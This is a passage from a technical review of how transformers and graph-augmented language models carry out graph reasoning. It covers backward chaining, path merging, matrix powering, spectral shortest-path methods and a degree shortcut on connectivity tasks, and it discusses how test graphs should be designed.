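| LLaGA, Arxiv | 77.0 | 77.0 | 74.4 |
| TEA-GLM, Cora | 13.3 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| TEA-GLM, PubMed | 83.7 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
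| TEA-GLM, Arxiv | 56.7 | 56.7 | 44.4 |

The most strongly activated tokens contribute almost nothing to the answer. For LLaGA, swapping sink tokens with other tokens or moving them to the front of the sequence also had little effect, although both changes disturb the positions that encode the tree.

The losses in the last column show that LLaGA uses some of its other tokens. They don't show that it uses neighbours, because the tokens removed at random can include the central node, whose own text is usually the best guide to its category. Removing two real neighbours while always keeping the central node would be a cleaner test. TEA-GLM's five tokens all come from the central node's vector, so its 12-point loss on Arxiv shows that the tokens matter there, but doesn't show which part of their content matters. On PubMed, removing two of the five made almost no difference, which is consistent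 with TEA-GLM's stability when Zhang, Yu and colleagues attacked the edges.

A token can also be a sink in this sense without receiving the most attention. In TEA-GLM, the sinks were mostly the first two graph tokens, but later graph tokens often received more attention. In LLaGA, attention to the two padding tokens was higher for nodes with fewer real tokens in their trees. An attention map can therefore change with the number of neighbours even though the tokens responsible have almost no influence on the answer. In the hand-built counting head, weight on a constant token was a useful signal of the number of neighbours. LLaGA has a similar signal, but removing the tokens that produce it lowered scores by at most 0.4 points on these three datasets.

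### Models that put the graph into attention

These failures don't transfer directly to models with structural bias. LLaGA has to infer connections from positions in a padded sequence, and TEA-GLM compresses a neighbourhood into a few vectors, but the Graph Transformer Language Model has direct access to individual edges through its biases. On GraphQA, it listed a node's neighbours correctly in 90.7% of cases, compared with 26.4% for GraphToken. The two systems use different language models, but the gap is large.

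Guan and colleagues make a more direct comparison by also putting the graph into the attention of the same kind of model. They limited how many hops apart two node tokens could be and still attend to each other. Training with attention limited to direct neighbours raised accuracy on Roman-Empire from 80.7% with ordinary causal attention to 83.1%, but lowered it on PubMed from 82.9% to 80.5%. Building the edges into attention can help, but the gain depends on the data, as it did for the small graph transformers that El and colleagues trained.

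They also applied the limit only at test time. On WikiCS, a model trained with ordinary causal attention was 77.5% accurate, and 77.9% when its node tokens could attend only to direct neighbours. It evidently didn't need attention between more distant nodes. It may not have needed attention between neighbours either, since the text tokens could still attend to every node token. Letting each node token attend only to itself would test this.

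The choice of task still matters for these models. Without its biases, the Graph Transformer Language Model loses about 50 points on GraphQA but only one on Cora. A good result on a citation network is therefore weak evidence of message passing in any of these architectures, because a model can get most of the answers from the text alone.

For tasks where the edges determine the answer, one could rewire the graph, recompute the biases and check whether the model gives the new correct answer. In the needle-in-a-graph test, one could change the edges but not the written references, which would show whether the model follows the edges or the references when they conflict. A model that passed these tests would be using the edges, but it could be reading the connections from its biases without passing messages.

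## Multi-step graph algorithms found inside trained transformers

Attention heads can learn to carry out graph algorithms that take several steps. The best evidence comes from small transformers trained from scratch on a single graph task. These models get the edges only from the prompt, not from a structural bias, so they have to work out longer connections themselves. In two of them, researchers identified most of the algorithm and showed that the answers depend on it. Neither algorithm is message passing in the strong sense, because in one model a single position follows a chain of edges, and in the other nodes soon begin to take information from nodes several hops away.

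None of these small models has learned a natural language, and each handles one kind of question. They show what heads can learn to do with a graph, but not what the heads of a large pretrained model do.

### Climbing a tree one level per layer

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that finds paths in 16-node trees. The prompt lists the edges as pairs of tokens, parent first, and then gives a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf (a node without children), and the model has to write the path from the root to it. The model has six layers with one attention head each and 1.2 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as Llama-3.2-1B. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

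The difficulty is choosing a child wherever the tree branches. The model writes no intermediate steps, so it has to find out within a single pass which branch leads to the goal. Working upwards from the goal avoids the choice, because every node has only one parent. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model does this, and they call the method backward chaining. For a tree with edges A→B, A→D and B→C, and goal C, it works like this:

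1. The head in layer 1 copies each parent into its child's position, so the position for C in the pair B, C now also stores B. The same head copies the goal, C, into the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.
2. In layer 2, the last position attends to the pair whose child is C and takes in the parent, B.
3. In layer 3, the last position attends to the pair whose child is B and takes in A.

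The last position now contains the chain C, B, A. Since A is the root, the next node on the path is B, not D. Layer 1 only gathers the edges, so a six-layer model can climb five levels.

Probes support the first step. A linear classifier could decode the complete edge from the child's position with an F1 score of 1.00 after layer 1, compared with 0.11 before that layer. The score was only 0.19 at the parent's position, because the causal mask prevents that position from attending to later tokens.

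The evidence for the climbing steps comes from causal scrubbing, which replaces an internal state with one from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. Under backward chaining, the head in layer 3 should deliver only the name of the node two levels above the goal. Its output should then be interchangeable with its output on a different tree that has the same node two levels above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps for each head and recovered close to 100% of the model's performance on paths of up to five steps. This is much stronger evidence than an attention map because it tests what information each head moves and whether the answer depends on it.

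Their analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the training prompts listed them in shuffled order. They also used one token for a node when it appears as a parent and a different one when it appears as a child, which makes the matching easier than in ordinary text.

### One position follows the chain

Backward chaining resembles message passing in that it advances one edge per layer and each step uses the result of the one before. But no information about the goal spreads from node to node. In message passing, C could send B a mark meaning "the goal is this way", and B could pass it on to A. The edge positions in this model can't do this, because the goal comes after the edges in the prompt and the causal mask stops them from attending to it. The position for B never contains the information that B leads to C. Only the first layer moves information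 from a node to its neighbour, and after that the edge positions serve as a lookup table for the last position.

In the later layers, the attention that determines the answer runs from one position to a few edges on one path. A score that compares attention between all pairs of nodes with the whole graph would therefore be low, even though the model follows edges exactly. This means a head can take part in a graph algorithm without satisfying the middle claim.

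### Parallel chains and a fallback for long paths

When the goal is more than five steps below the root, the model starts additional chains at what Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, which are positions whose own content is no longer needed, such as a comma. At each register token, the model selects a node and climbs from it, at the same time as it climbs from the goal at the last position. The selection depends mostly on the register token's position and not on the goal, which register tokens cannot access. At position 36, for example, the model usually selects node 6, unless that node is a leaf or hasn't yet appeared in the prompt.

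The last position then joins the chains. Suppose it has climbed from the goal G to C and then to B, while a register token has climbed from B to E and then to A. Copying the second chain extends the first by two levels in one step.

A probe could read the expected chains from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score of about 93%. To test whether the model uses these chains, Brinkmann and colleagues overwrote the register tokens at that point with states from other trees. The change had no effect for paths of up to four steps, a minimal effect at five and a significant effect for longer paths. We would expect this result if the extra chains matter only when the main chain is too short.

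Even then, the model doesn't depend on these chains alone. The heads in the last two layers also apply a simple rule that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. These heads attend to every edge except those that start at the current node, and each edge they attend to raises its parent's score and lowers its child's. The scores of leaves elsewhere in the tree therefore fall, while those of ordinary inner nodes stay about the same. The score of a child of the current node isn't lowered, because the heads ignore the edge leading to it, and it rises if that child has children.

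The rule does not depend on the goal, but it often works on long paths. A path of 13 steps passes through 14 of the 16 nodes, so only two nodes remain to form wrong branches, and a wrong branch with a single node is a leaf. Brinkmann and colleagues found this rule partly because causal scrubbing failed on long paths, where swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the model give wrong answers with high confidence. Leaving the relevant contributions of these heads in place recovered most of the performance on paths of all lengths.

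The 99.7% accuracy thus comes from combining an exact method for short paths, a way of joining partial results, and a guess. Testing only the answers would not have separated these three unless the test grouped the trees by path length and included long wrong branches.

### Path merging

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues found an algorithm in which every node takes part. The task is to find the next node on a route from a start node to a goal in a directed graph without cycles. Unlike in a tree, a node can have several parents, so climbing from the goal can require choosing between them. The main model has six layers with one head each and handles graphs of up to 41 nodes. It has no causal mask, so information can pass between positions in both directions.

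According to Saparov and colleagues, each node's position stores a set of nodes that the node can reach, or that can reach it. In each layer, the position copies the set stored for a node at the edge of its own set and merges the two. If A's set extends to C and C's set extends to E, one copy extends A's set to E.

The sets can grow faster than in message passing, because each layer can double the distance they cover instead of adding one hop. For one trained model, Saparov and colleagues measured which nodes copied from which along the route from start to goal, using 100 graphs. The second column of this table gives the most common distance. The third column follows from it if each copy transfers the whole set, and the last shows the reach of ordinary message passing:

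| Layer | Hops to the node copied from | Reach with path merging | Reach with message passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The first two layers are compatible with message passing along the edges. From layer 3 onwards, nodes read directly from nodes that are not their neighbours, so the process is no longer message passing on the input graph, and an attention map from layer 3 or 4 would match few of that graph's edges. One could describe the process as message passing on a different graph in each layer, with edges joining nodes two or four hops apart, which is close to matrix powering.

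The pattern was less regular in a second model, where two layers seemed to search backwards from the goal and two forwards from the start. The models also don't always merge the largest sets available. One model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. If it had always doubled its reach, it should have handled longer searches too.

The training task may explain why this model learned to make longer jumps. The model had to search up to 20 steps with only six layers. Moving one hop per layer would cover at most six steps, or 12 if the search ran from both ends, so message passing could not have solved the hardest cases. The needle-in-a-graph test does not require longer jumps, so the Graph Transformer Language Model could relay information from node to node there. But small transformers have learned versions of two alternatives to this relay, following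 the chain from a single position and combining references to cover twice the distance.

### Reconstructing the computation

Brinkmann and colleagues began with a hypothesis about each head and then tested it. Saparov and colleagues instead built a procedure that reconstructs the computation for one input at a time:

1. Run the model and record its internal states and attention weights.
2. In the last layer, change each of the last token's attention weights, either to zero or to the largest weight in its row. Keep the weights whose change lowers the score of the model's answer by more than a set threshold.
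3. Do the same in the earlier layers. Keep the weights that affect the answer or the important weights in the last layer.
4. For each weight kept, find the parts of the input that determine it. To do this, replace a node's name with an unused one, or remove the information about a token's position, and measure how much the match between query and key changes.
5. Link the remaining operations from the first layer to the last, and discard those that don't lead to the answer.

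An input counted as explained if, for every node on the route, an unbroken series of merges led from that node's token to the last token. Path merging explained almost all of 2,000 inputs, 100 for each search distance, in the trained models. The procedure did not find the algorithm in an untrained control model, so it does not find path merging in every transformer. Vajda's attention map lacks this kind of check.

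Saparov and colleagues' procedure discards attention operations that are neither merges nor copies from nodes reachable from the start or goal, so it can find path merging but can't show that the model does nothing else. They acknowledge that the model may use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples. Causal scrubbing is better at exposing an incomplete hypothesis, because the model's performance drops when the hypothesis leaves something out, as it did for long paths in Brinkmann and colleagues' study.

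Step 2 includes raising weights as well as removing them because, in some layers, a token attended strongly to every token except the one whose information it received. This is possible because an average that leaves out one item differs from the full average by an amount that depends on that item, so a later layer can recover the omitted item. The heads that Vajda describes as the inverse of message passing might also convey information about a node's own component by leaving that component out.

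### Where training fails

Whether the model learned path merging depended heavily on its training graphs. When Saparov and colleagues generated edges at random, the goal was typically one or two steps of search away. A model trained on these graphs had low accuracy on longer searches, even at distances that occurred in training, such as five steps. Near-perfect accuracy required training on a set of graphs with equal numbers of short and long searches and no easy shortcuts. High accuracy on random graphs is therefore weak evidence of a multi-step algorithm, because few of the questions may need one.

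Larger graphs made the task harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, training each model on 236 million examples. As the maximum size grew, the share of models that learned the task fell towards zero. Making the models larger didn't solve this. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached an early plateau faster, but their size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to get past it.

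The task was easier when the model could write out its search one node at a time, and three layers were enough for all the graph sizes tested. Training still became harder as the graphs grew. Results were similar when the edges were sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

Saparov and colleagues trained only small models from random weights, so their experiments support a narrower conclusion than theirs, which is that larger models won't acquire robust search through standard training. A pretrained model already has heads that copy and match tokens, and a model with a structural bias doesn't need to gather edges from a list. The failures do show that a model with enough layers for an algorithm may still not learn it.

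### A transformer that receives node and edge tokens

Shin and colleagues studied a setting closer to a graph-augmented language model. Their transformer receives a graph as a sequence of node and edge tokens. It is an encoder, so it has no causal mask, and it is based on T5, an architecture developed for language. They examined three tasks: counting a node's neighbours, deciding whether a node belongs to a ring, and finding the shortest-path length between nodes.

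A linear probe can read the number of neighbours from the residual stream in the early layers, and the model uses this number directly for the first task. Counting neighbours requires only one hop, so the model could be doing a single round of message passing from edge tokens to node tokens. This result can't show whether information travels further.

Shin and colleagues found no circuit for detecting cycles, and found that the model determines ring membership by gathering evidence that nodes are not in a ring. The number of neighbours provides some of this evidence, since a node with only one neighbour can't be in a ring. But it isn't enough for every node, because in the path from A through B to C, B has two neighbours and isn't in a ring.

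An algorithm can handle such cases by repeatedly removing nodes with fewer than two remaining neighbours. In the path, it would remove A and C first and then B. This is message passing, because each node's removal affects its neighbours in the next round. But a model could instead learn which local patterns rarely occur in rings, without any repeated removal. Both methods would count as gathering non-ring evidence. To distinguish them, one could attach tails of different lengths to a ring and check whether nodes further along the tail need more layers before a probe classifies them correctly.

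The shortest-path result comes closest to a multi-step algorithm. Activation patching, which copies internal states between runs to measure their effect, supported a pipeline in which early heads process which nodes are adjacent, a single head in the middle of the network transforms this information, and later layers refine a representation of distance. One of the two published abstracts calls the middle head an "adjacency-copy head", while the other describes it as performing what resembles a breadth-first search tree selection.

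Copying adjacency requires only the graph's edges, while selecting a breadth-first search tree also requires information about distances. Breadth-first search visits all nodes one hop from the start, then all nodes two hops away, and so on. Its tree links each node to a neighbour one hop closer to the start. A single head could therefore select the tree only if earlier layers had already found the distances. Both abstracts describe the early stage as handling local structure, so adjacency copying is the safer description.

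Changing the question would distinguish a tree-selecting head from one that copies adjacency. In the five-node example, B has neighbours A and C. A tree-selecting head at B should attend to A if the question is about distances from A, and to C if it is about distances from C. A head that copies adjacency should attend to both neighbours in both cases. Under either description, the head could perform one round of message passing, but it would not be a complete message-passing algorithm.

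A pattern that looks like breadth-first search can also mislead. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) re-examined Coconut, a model that does its intermediate reasoning in internal vectors instead of words. Earlier work had reported that Coconut's probabilities spread over a graph level by level, as in breadth-first search. But matched controls, such as models without this kind of internal reasoning, reproduced or inverted the pattern, so it wasn't specific to the mechanism that was supposed to cause it.

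Shin and colleagues also found that heads developed distinct roles when the order of the nodes was shuffled during training, but specialised only weakly when the order was fixed. A plausible reason is that a fixed order lets the model use a node's place in the sequence instead of the edges.

### Shortest paths from a spectral representation

A transformer can find shortest paths without a search that spreads from node to node. *Spectral Journey* (2025) analyses two-layer decoder-only transformers that learned to write out shortest paths after training on connected graphs of up to ten nodes. A single attention head was enough, though more heads made learning faster for the same number of parameters.

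The models' representation of the edges correlated with the spectrum of the line graph, meaning its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, like those in the spectral tokens discussed earlier. The line graph has one node for each edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. Edges that are close together in the original graph tend to have similar entries in the leading eigenvectors, so a model can choose the next edge by comparing distances in this representation. The paper turns this idea into an approximate path-finding algorithm.

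When the models chose an edge, they attended strongly to edges containing the current node or the target. On an attention map, this could easily be mistaken for gathering messages from neighbours, but the information about distant parts of the graph would come from each edge's representation rather than from a series of hops. The evidence is weaker than for backward chaining, since a correlation with the spectrum doesn't prove that the models use it. Still, the spectral explanation is a serious alternative to message passing for the Graph Transformer Language Model, whose magnetic Laplacian bias also comes from a spectrum.

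### Circuit tracing and memorised edges

Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, looked for mechanisms common to several graph tasks. They trained small, five-layer GPT-2-type transformers to find paths, find paths through nodes with attributes, and extract patterns such as triangles. They then used circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the model with networks whose features are easier to interpret and estimates how much each feature at each token contributes to the next prediction.

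In one example, the model has to predict node 5 in the path from 4 through 5 to 7, and the trace shows that it combines the edges (4, 5) and (5, 7). In a triangle task, information from nodes 23 and 40 merges into the position for node 27, mostly in the upper layers. Dai and colleagues call this token merging. They also measured the share of tokens in a trace that were relevant to the answer, such as tokens for nodes in the correct pattern. For pattern extraction, this share was between 0.7 and 0.9. In path-finding, many relevant edges appeared in the first two layers on sparser graphs, while the model relied more on layer 3 on denser graphs.

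Finding that a model merges tokens doesn't settle whether it passes messages, because at least three algorithms could produce a trace in which relevant tokens combine over several layers. Backward chaining merges edges into one position, path merging merges sets across many positions, and message passing merges the vectors of neighbours. The traces are also estimates of contributions, made without removing a merged edge to see whether the answer changes.

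Dai and colleagues found that their models memorised edges from training. They drew all the training graphs from one larger graph, so the same edges appeared repeatedly. Given only a node's name, a model could later predict that node's neighbours. In a model with vectors of length 192, the embedding layer alone, which converts tokens to vectors before any attention, encoded all of a node's neighbours.

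The model learned to rely on memory before it learned to use the prompt. When the larger graph had ten nodes, the model soon found correct paths in it 100% of the time given only the start and end nodes, but it learned more slowly to keep to the edges listed in the prompt. With 50 nodes, its paths stayed within the edges of the larger graph more often than within those listed in the prompt.

If a model saw a graph's edges in training, it may recall them, so a correct path is not evidence that its heads moved information along the edges in the prompt. Brinkmann and colleagues avoided this problem by generating a new tree for each example, and Saparov and colleagues also generated a new graph for each example. Benchmarks such as Cora are more exposed to this problem because their training and test papers belong to the same citation network. Renaming the nodes would stop a model from using remembered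 edges in a synthetic graph, but not in a citation network, where a paper's text still identifies it.

### Proofs that training can find a search algorithm

The small models show that training sometimes finds a graph algorithm. Two theoretical papers prove that training must find one under certain conditions. Both simplify the model considerably, and in both the model writes out its steps instead of completing them in one forward pass.

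*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of tree task as Brinkmann and colleagues, but with a one-layer transformer. To get from the goal to the root, one head finds the edge whose child is the current node and writes down its parent, which becomes the next current node. To write the path from the root to the goal, the model first writes it backwards and then reverses it. This requires a second head that detects when the path has reached the root and switches direction.

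The proof follows how the attention scores change during training. For the backward task, the score for the matching edge grows, while the scores for all other edges stay small. If the difference is α and the prompt has n positions, the right edge gets the weight

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\alpha}}$$

which is the formula for leakage from the hand-built averaging head, with one neighbour. A tree of 31 nodes takes up 32 positions in this set-up, so the weight is 0.83 when α is 5 and 0.999 when α is 10. Yang and colleagues prove that continued training brings the error as close to zero as desired, on new trees as well as on the training trees. In an experiment, they trained on perfectly regular binary trees and tested on 1,024 trees of varied shapes, and the test error also approached zero.

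Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove a similar result for depth-first search on directed graphs, which can contain cycles and dead ends. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it can and then returns to the last node with an unexplored child. Their model has two layers. The first copies each token into the next position, which places both ends of an edge together, as in Brinkmann and colleagues' model. The second has two heads:

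- The forward head gives points to every child of the current node and subtracts points from nodes that the model has already written down.
- The backtracking head gives a smaller number of points to the node from which the search arrived.

The search therefore moves to an unexplored child whenever one exists and otherwise goes back. Training used a single graph shape with its nodes renamed in every possible way, but Ma and Sojoudi prove that the error approaches zero for all directed graphs with the same number of nodes. They tested this prediction on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs of 16 nodes. The model classified most states correctly early in training. The last states it learned to classify correctly were those in which a node had an edge back to the node the search had come from, because both heads then gave points to the same wrong move.

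These proofs go further than the constructions by Ying and colleagues and by Müller and Morris, which show only that suitable weights exist. But the models had less to learn than an ordinary transformer, because both papers fix what the heads move and train only where they read it from. Vajda's clique experiment did the same by freezing Llama's weights. Ma and Sojoudi also fix the whole first layer and start the trainable weights in a favourable arrangement.

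Neither algorithm is message passing in the strong sense, because the positions that represent the graph don't pass information to one another over successive rounds. At each step, one position reads edges that touch the current node, and the model writes the result into the sequence for use in the next step.

Ma and Sojoudi describe a deeper model that works out connections before it writes anything. After gathering each node's children, it doubles the search distance in every further layer, so a model with k layers can search $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead. Six layers would allow nine steps, and ten layers would allow 129. Saparov and colleagues found the same kind of growth in a trained model, but Ma and Sojoudi constructed their deeper model by choosing its weights, and their theorem about training covers only the two-layer model.

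## Telling an algorithm from a shortcut on graph connectivity

A transformer can answer nearly every connectivity question about random graphs correctly and still fail on graphs that look easy. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a billion random 20-node graphs, where each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present. Each node's token contained its row of the adjacency matrix, and the model had to predict for every pair of nodes whether a path joins them. The models classified every pair correctly on almost all new random graphs, but on almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques.

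This scoring is strict because one wrong pair among the 190 in a 20-node graph counts as a failure, so a score near zero doesn't mean that most pairs were wrong. But a correct algorithm would make no mistakes here, and adding layers or changing the training settings didn't help. Ye and colleagues therefore worked out which algorithm such a model could run and what it had learned instead.

### Matrix powering

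The algorithm is matrix powering, which finds connected nodes by repeatedly multiplying the adjacency matrix by itself. Let M be the adjacency matrix with every diagonal entry set to 1, as if each node had an edge to itself. A walk can then stay at a node, so the k-th power of M has a positive entry for two nodes exactly when they are at most k hops apart. In the five-node graph with edges A–B, B–C and D–E, the entry for A and D is 0 in every power.

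The power of M needed depends on the graph's diameter, the largest number of hops between any two connected nodes. The five-node graph has a diameter of 2, so M² is enough to determine whether any two of its nodes are connected.

Attention can compute these powers because an attention score is a product of two vectors. Ye and colleagues analyse a simplified model called the Disentangled Transformer. It has no feed-forward networks, it sets negative attention scores to zero instead of applying a softmax, and each layer appends its output to a node's vector instead of adding it. With suitable weights, the first layer works like this:

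1. Node i starts with row i of M, which lists the node itself and its neighbours.
2. The score for nodes i and j is the dot product of their rows. This counts the nodes that appear in both lists, which is the entry for i and j in M². It is positive if the two nodes are at most two hops apart.
3. Node i adds up the rows of all nodes with a positive score, weighted by the scores. Those rows extend one hop further, so the sum is row i of M² × M, or M³.

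The second layer does the same with the rows of M³ and produces M⁹. Each layer triples the reach, so L layers can solve every graph with diameter up to 3^L.

Even in the first layer, a node reads directly from nodes two hops away, which are identifiable because their lists overlap with its own. This is therefore not message passing on the input graph.

Ye and colleagues also prove that no nonnegative weights can do better. For any such weights, the model fails on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1, provided the graph has enough nodes. The proof considers two cases. If the model never gives a positive score to two unconnected nodes, information spreads only through overlapping lists, and its reach can at most triple with each layer. If the model does give some unconnected pair a positive score, one can keep the few edges that cause the mistake and arrange the unused nodes into a long chain,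 which produces a graph of the required diameter on which the model still makes the mistake.

Trained models had the same limit even when their weights could be negative. Disentangled Transformers with two and three layers were at least 99% accurate for pairs up to 9 and 27 hops apart, respectively, and unreliable beyond that. A two-layer model with feed-forward networks and an ordinary residual stream had the same nine-hop limit. It also had no softmax, so the limit may not carry over exactly to language models. The ends of a ten-node chain are nine hops apart, so the two-layer models that failed on two chains had enough layers to solve them.

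### The degree shortcut

A node's degree is its number of neighbours, here including the node itself because of the added diagonal. Ye and colleagues show that if a layer treats all nodes alike, its weights split into two parts. Applied to the rows of M, the first layer's score for nodes i and j becomes

$$s_{ij} = a\,(M^2)_{ij} + b\,d_i d_j$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the degrees and training sets a and b. The first part matches the two lists entry by entry, which counts shared neighbours and leads to matrix powering. The second compares every entry in one list with every entry in the other, so it depends only on how long the lists are.

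Node degrees help predict whether two nodes in a random graph are connected. A sparse random graph often has one large component and several small ones, and nodes with many neighbours tend to be in the large one. Two such nodes are therefore probably connected.

Two separate cliques of four nodes remove this clue:

| Pair | Entry in M² | Entry in M³ | Product of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same clique | 4 | 16 | 16 |
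| Different cliques | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Every power of M is zero between the cliques, so matrix powering separates them. A degree rule must give all 28 pairs the same answer. If that answer is "connected", it is right for the 12 pairs within a clique and wrong for the 16 pairs between cliques.

Chains cause both false positives and false negatives. In the five-node graph, the product of degrees is 4 for A and C, which are connected. It is also 4 for A and D, and 6 for B and D, though no path joins either pair. Any threshold low enough to classify A and C as connected also misclassifies the other two pairs.

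### Why the training data matters

To see when the shortcut arises, Ye and colleagues tracked the two parts of the weights while training a one-layer model on eight-node random graphs. Both parts grew during roughly the first 200 of 10,000 steps, because both help with connected pairs that are close together. After that, they competed. Errors on unconnected pairs shrink the degree part when it gives those pairs a positive score. Errors on connected pairs more than 3^L hops apart increase it, because only the degree part can raise their score. The outcome depends on the balance of these two kinds of pairs in the training data.

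Ye and colleagues prove that the degree part disappears if the downward push is stronger. The theorem takes that condition as given and doesn't establish how many distant pairs are too many. Their experiments give a rough idea. A small share of graphs beyond the model's capacity did no harm, and models still solved the two-chain graphs perfectly when the shared-neighbour part made up more than about 90% of the weights, measured by squared size.

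The fix is to leave out training graphs with a diameter above 3^L. In the one-layer model, this raised the shared-neighbour part's share to almost 100%. A two-layer transformer trained only on 20-node graphs with a diameter of up to 9 could solve the two-chain graphs and did better on two cliques. The architecture was the same as in the original experiment, so the improvement came from the change in data.

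Training only on easy graphs is not enough, however. One layer can cover three hops, but a one-layer model trained on graphs with diameters of at most 2 solved only the shorter of two test chains. When the training graphs had diameters of up to 4, it struggled on both chains. It did best when they had diameters of up to 3, the most that one layer can cover.

The training data lacked graphs at the limit of what the deeper models could handle, which may also explain why adding layers didn't fix the original models. Pairs beyond the model's capacity can't have caused those failures, because three layers can cover 27 hops and no 20-node graph has a diameter above 19.

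The same applies to the connectivity task on which Vajda trained the Graph Transformer Language Model. If every connected component in the task's graphs was a clique, the model could have reached perfect accuracy without learning to search beyond one hop.

### Reach by depth

Algorithms that extend their reach at different rates should fail at different distances. This makes accuracy by distance a useful test:

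| Layers | Message passing | Path merging | Matrix powering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 27 |

To use this test, one would train models with one, two and three layers on graphs with long paths, then plot accuracy against the number of hops between the two nodes. The test also needs unconnected pairs with similar degrees. Otherwise a model that always answers "connected" would seem to detect paths of any length.

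The last two columns assume that every node starts with a list of its neighbours. Message passing would reach one hop further if it started with the same lists. The path-merging models that Saparov, Pawar and colleagues studied started without them and reached only four hops in three layers. It is therefore safer to look at how the limit changes as layers are added than at its exact value. Each added layer extends the limit by one hop for message passing and multiplies it for the other two.

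Reach is also only an upper limit on what a model gets right. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that applies a single attention layer repeatedly, tripling its reach each time. They trained it with three repetitions on graphs of eight separate four-node chains and tested it on two 16-node chains. With six repetitions, all its answers were correct. The model missed connected pairs when it ran too few repetitions and marked unconnected pairs as connected when it ran too many.

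The ends of a 16-node chain are 15 hops apart, and three repetitions can cover 27 hops. But this model spreads values by averaging, and too little of one end's value reaches the other to pass the threshold for "connected". Accuracy can therefore fall well before the theoretical limit. The false connections have the same cause as the leak in the hand-built averaging head. At the setting that training reaches, each repetition also moves every node's values slightly towards the average over the whole graph, which eventually blurs the boundary between components. Yang and colleagues prove that training leaves such a bias whenever it uses too few repetitions to finish the averaging.

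Structural bias, like additional layers, can give a model information about distant nodes. The Graph Transformer Language Model has 16 layers, so message passing could cover 16 hops, but its random-walk bias spans 15 steps and its magnetic Laplacian bias can span a whole component. A cleaner test would use a version trained with only the random-walk bias. If two nodes are at least 16 hops apart, all the walk probabilities between them are zero, just as they are for unconnected nodes. The model could distinguish the two cases only by combining information about the nodes in between.

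### Solutions based on coordinates

A method can be correct without searching the graph. The two-layer models in *Spectral Journey* reached 99.4% accuracy on graphs not seen in training, apparently by comparing distances between edges in their spectral representation.

In a chain V–W–X–Y–Z, the first useful eigenvector of the line graph gives the four edges, in order, the values 0.58, 0.41, −0.41 and −0.58. If the path has reached W and the target is Z, the available edges are V–W (0.58) and W–X (0.41), and the edge at the target is Y–Z (−0.58). The value of W–X is closer to that of Y–Z, so the path continues to X. This choice takes one comparison, however long the chain is, and no node has to pass anything to its neighbour.

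In support of this explanation, distances between edges in the model and in the eigenvectors had a similarity of up to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. A program that followed the spectral method without a neural network found 99.3% of the shortest paths. The explanation also predicts that representing a graph's line graph in full requires vectors at least as long as the graph's number of edges, which is at most 45 for ten nodes. As predicted, models with vectors of length 64 learned the task, while those with length 32 failed unless the training graphs had fewer edges.

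Accuracy also improved at the same time for paths of three, four and more nodes, which fits a comparison of distances better than a search that gradually gets longer.

Still, the match in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. One eigenvector was enough for about 80% of graphs and the rest needed more, so the program's score depends partly on choosing the right number for each graph. Two methods that are both right 99% of the time could also make different mistakes. And in a graph of ten nodes, if a model merely placed edges that share a node close together, that placement would probably correlate with the eigenvectors too.

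Models can also learn coordinates for nodes. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer transformers on yes/no questions about one fixed directed graph. Each question gave only the names of two nodes. The models did well on grids, where each edge increases one coordinate by 1, so a path from u to v exists exactly when no coordinate of v is smaller than the matching coordinate of u. A model that has stored the coordinates in its weights can answer by comparing them.

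The models had more trouble with graphs of many separate chains, which Roy and Saparov attribute to the lack of a simple coordinate system. But two coordinates are enough for any number of chains. If every chain has fewer than 100 nodes, node i of chain c can have the coordinates (100c + i, i − 100c). Both coordinates then increase along the edges of a chain, while from a node in one chain to a node in another, one coordinate increases and the other decreases. The obstacle must therefore be that training doesn't find such coordinates.

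### Choosing test graphs

Chains and cliques were in use as tests for language models before Ye and colleagues explained why they work. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, suspected that models judged connectivity by how often a prompt mentioned each node, which reflects its degree. They asked text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, about the two ends of a chain and about nodes in two separate dense clusters. These are its accuracies (%) with three kinds of prompt:

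| | Ordinary graphs | Chains | Dense clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | 83.3 | 45.0 | 73.3 |
| Solved examples with reasoning | 85.3 | 40.8 | 85.0 |
| Request to reason, no examples | 66.0 | 92.5 | 52.5 |

The degree shortcut predicts low scores on both special sets, but only the first prompt produced that pattern. The other rows are hard to interpret because the right answer is always yes for the chains and always no for the clusters. A model that leans towards "no" would produce something like the second row, and one that leans towards "yes" would produce something like the third. Each type of graph needs some questions whose answer is yes and some whose answer is no.

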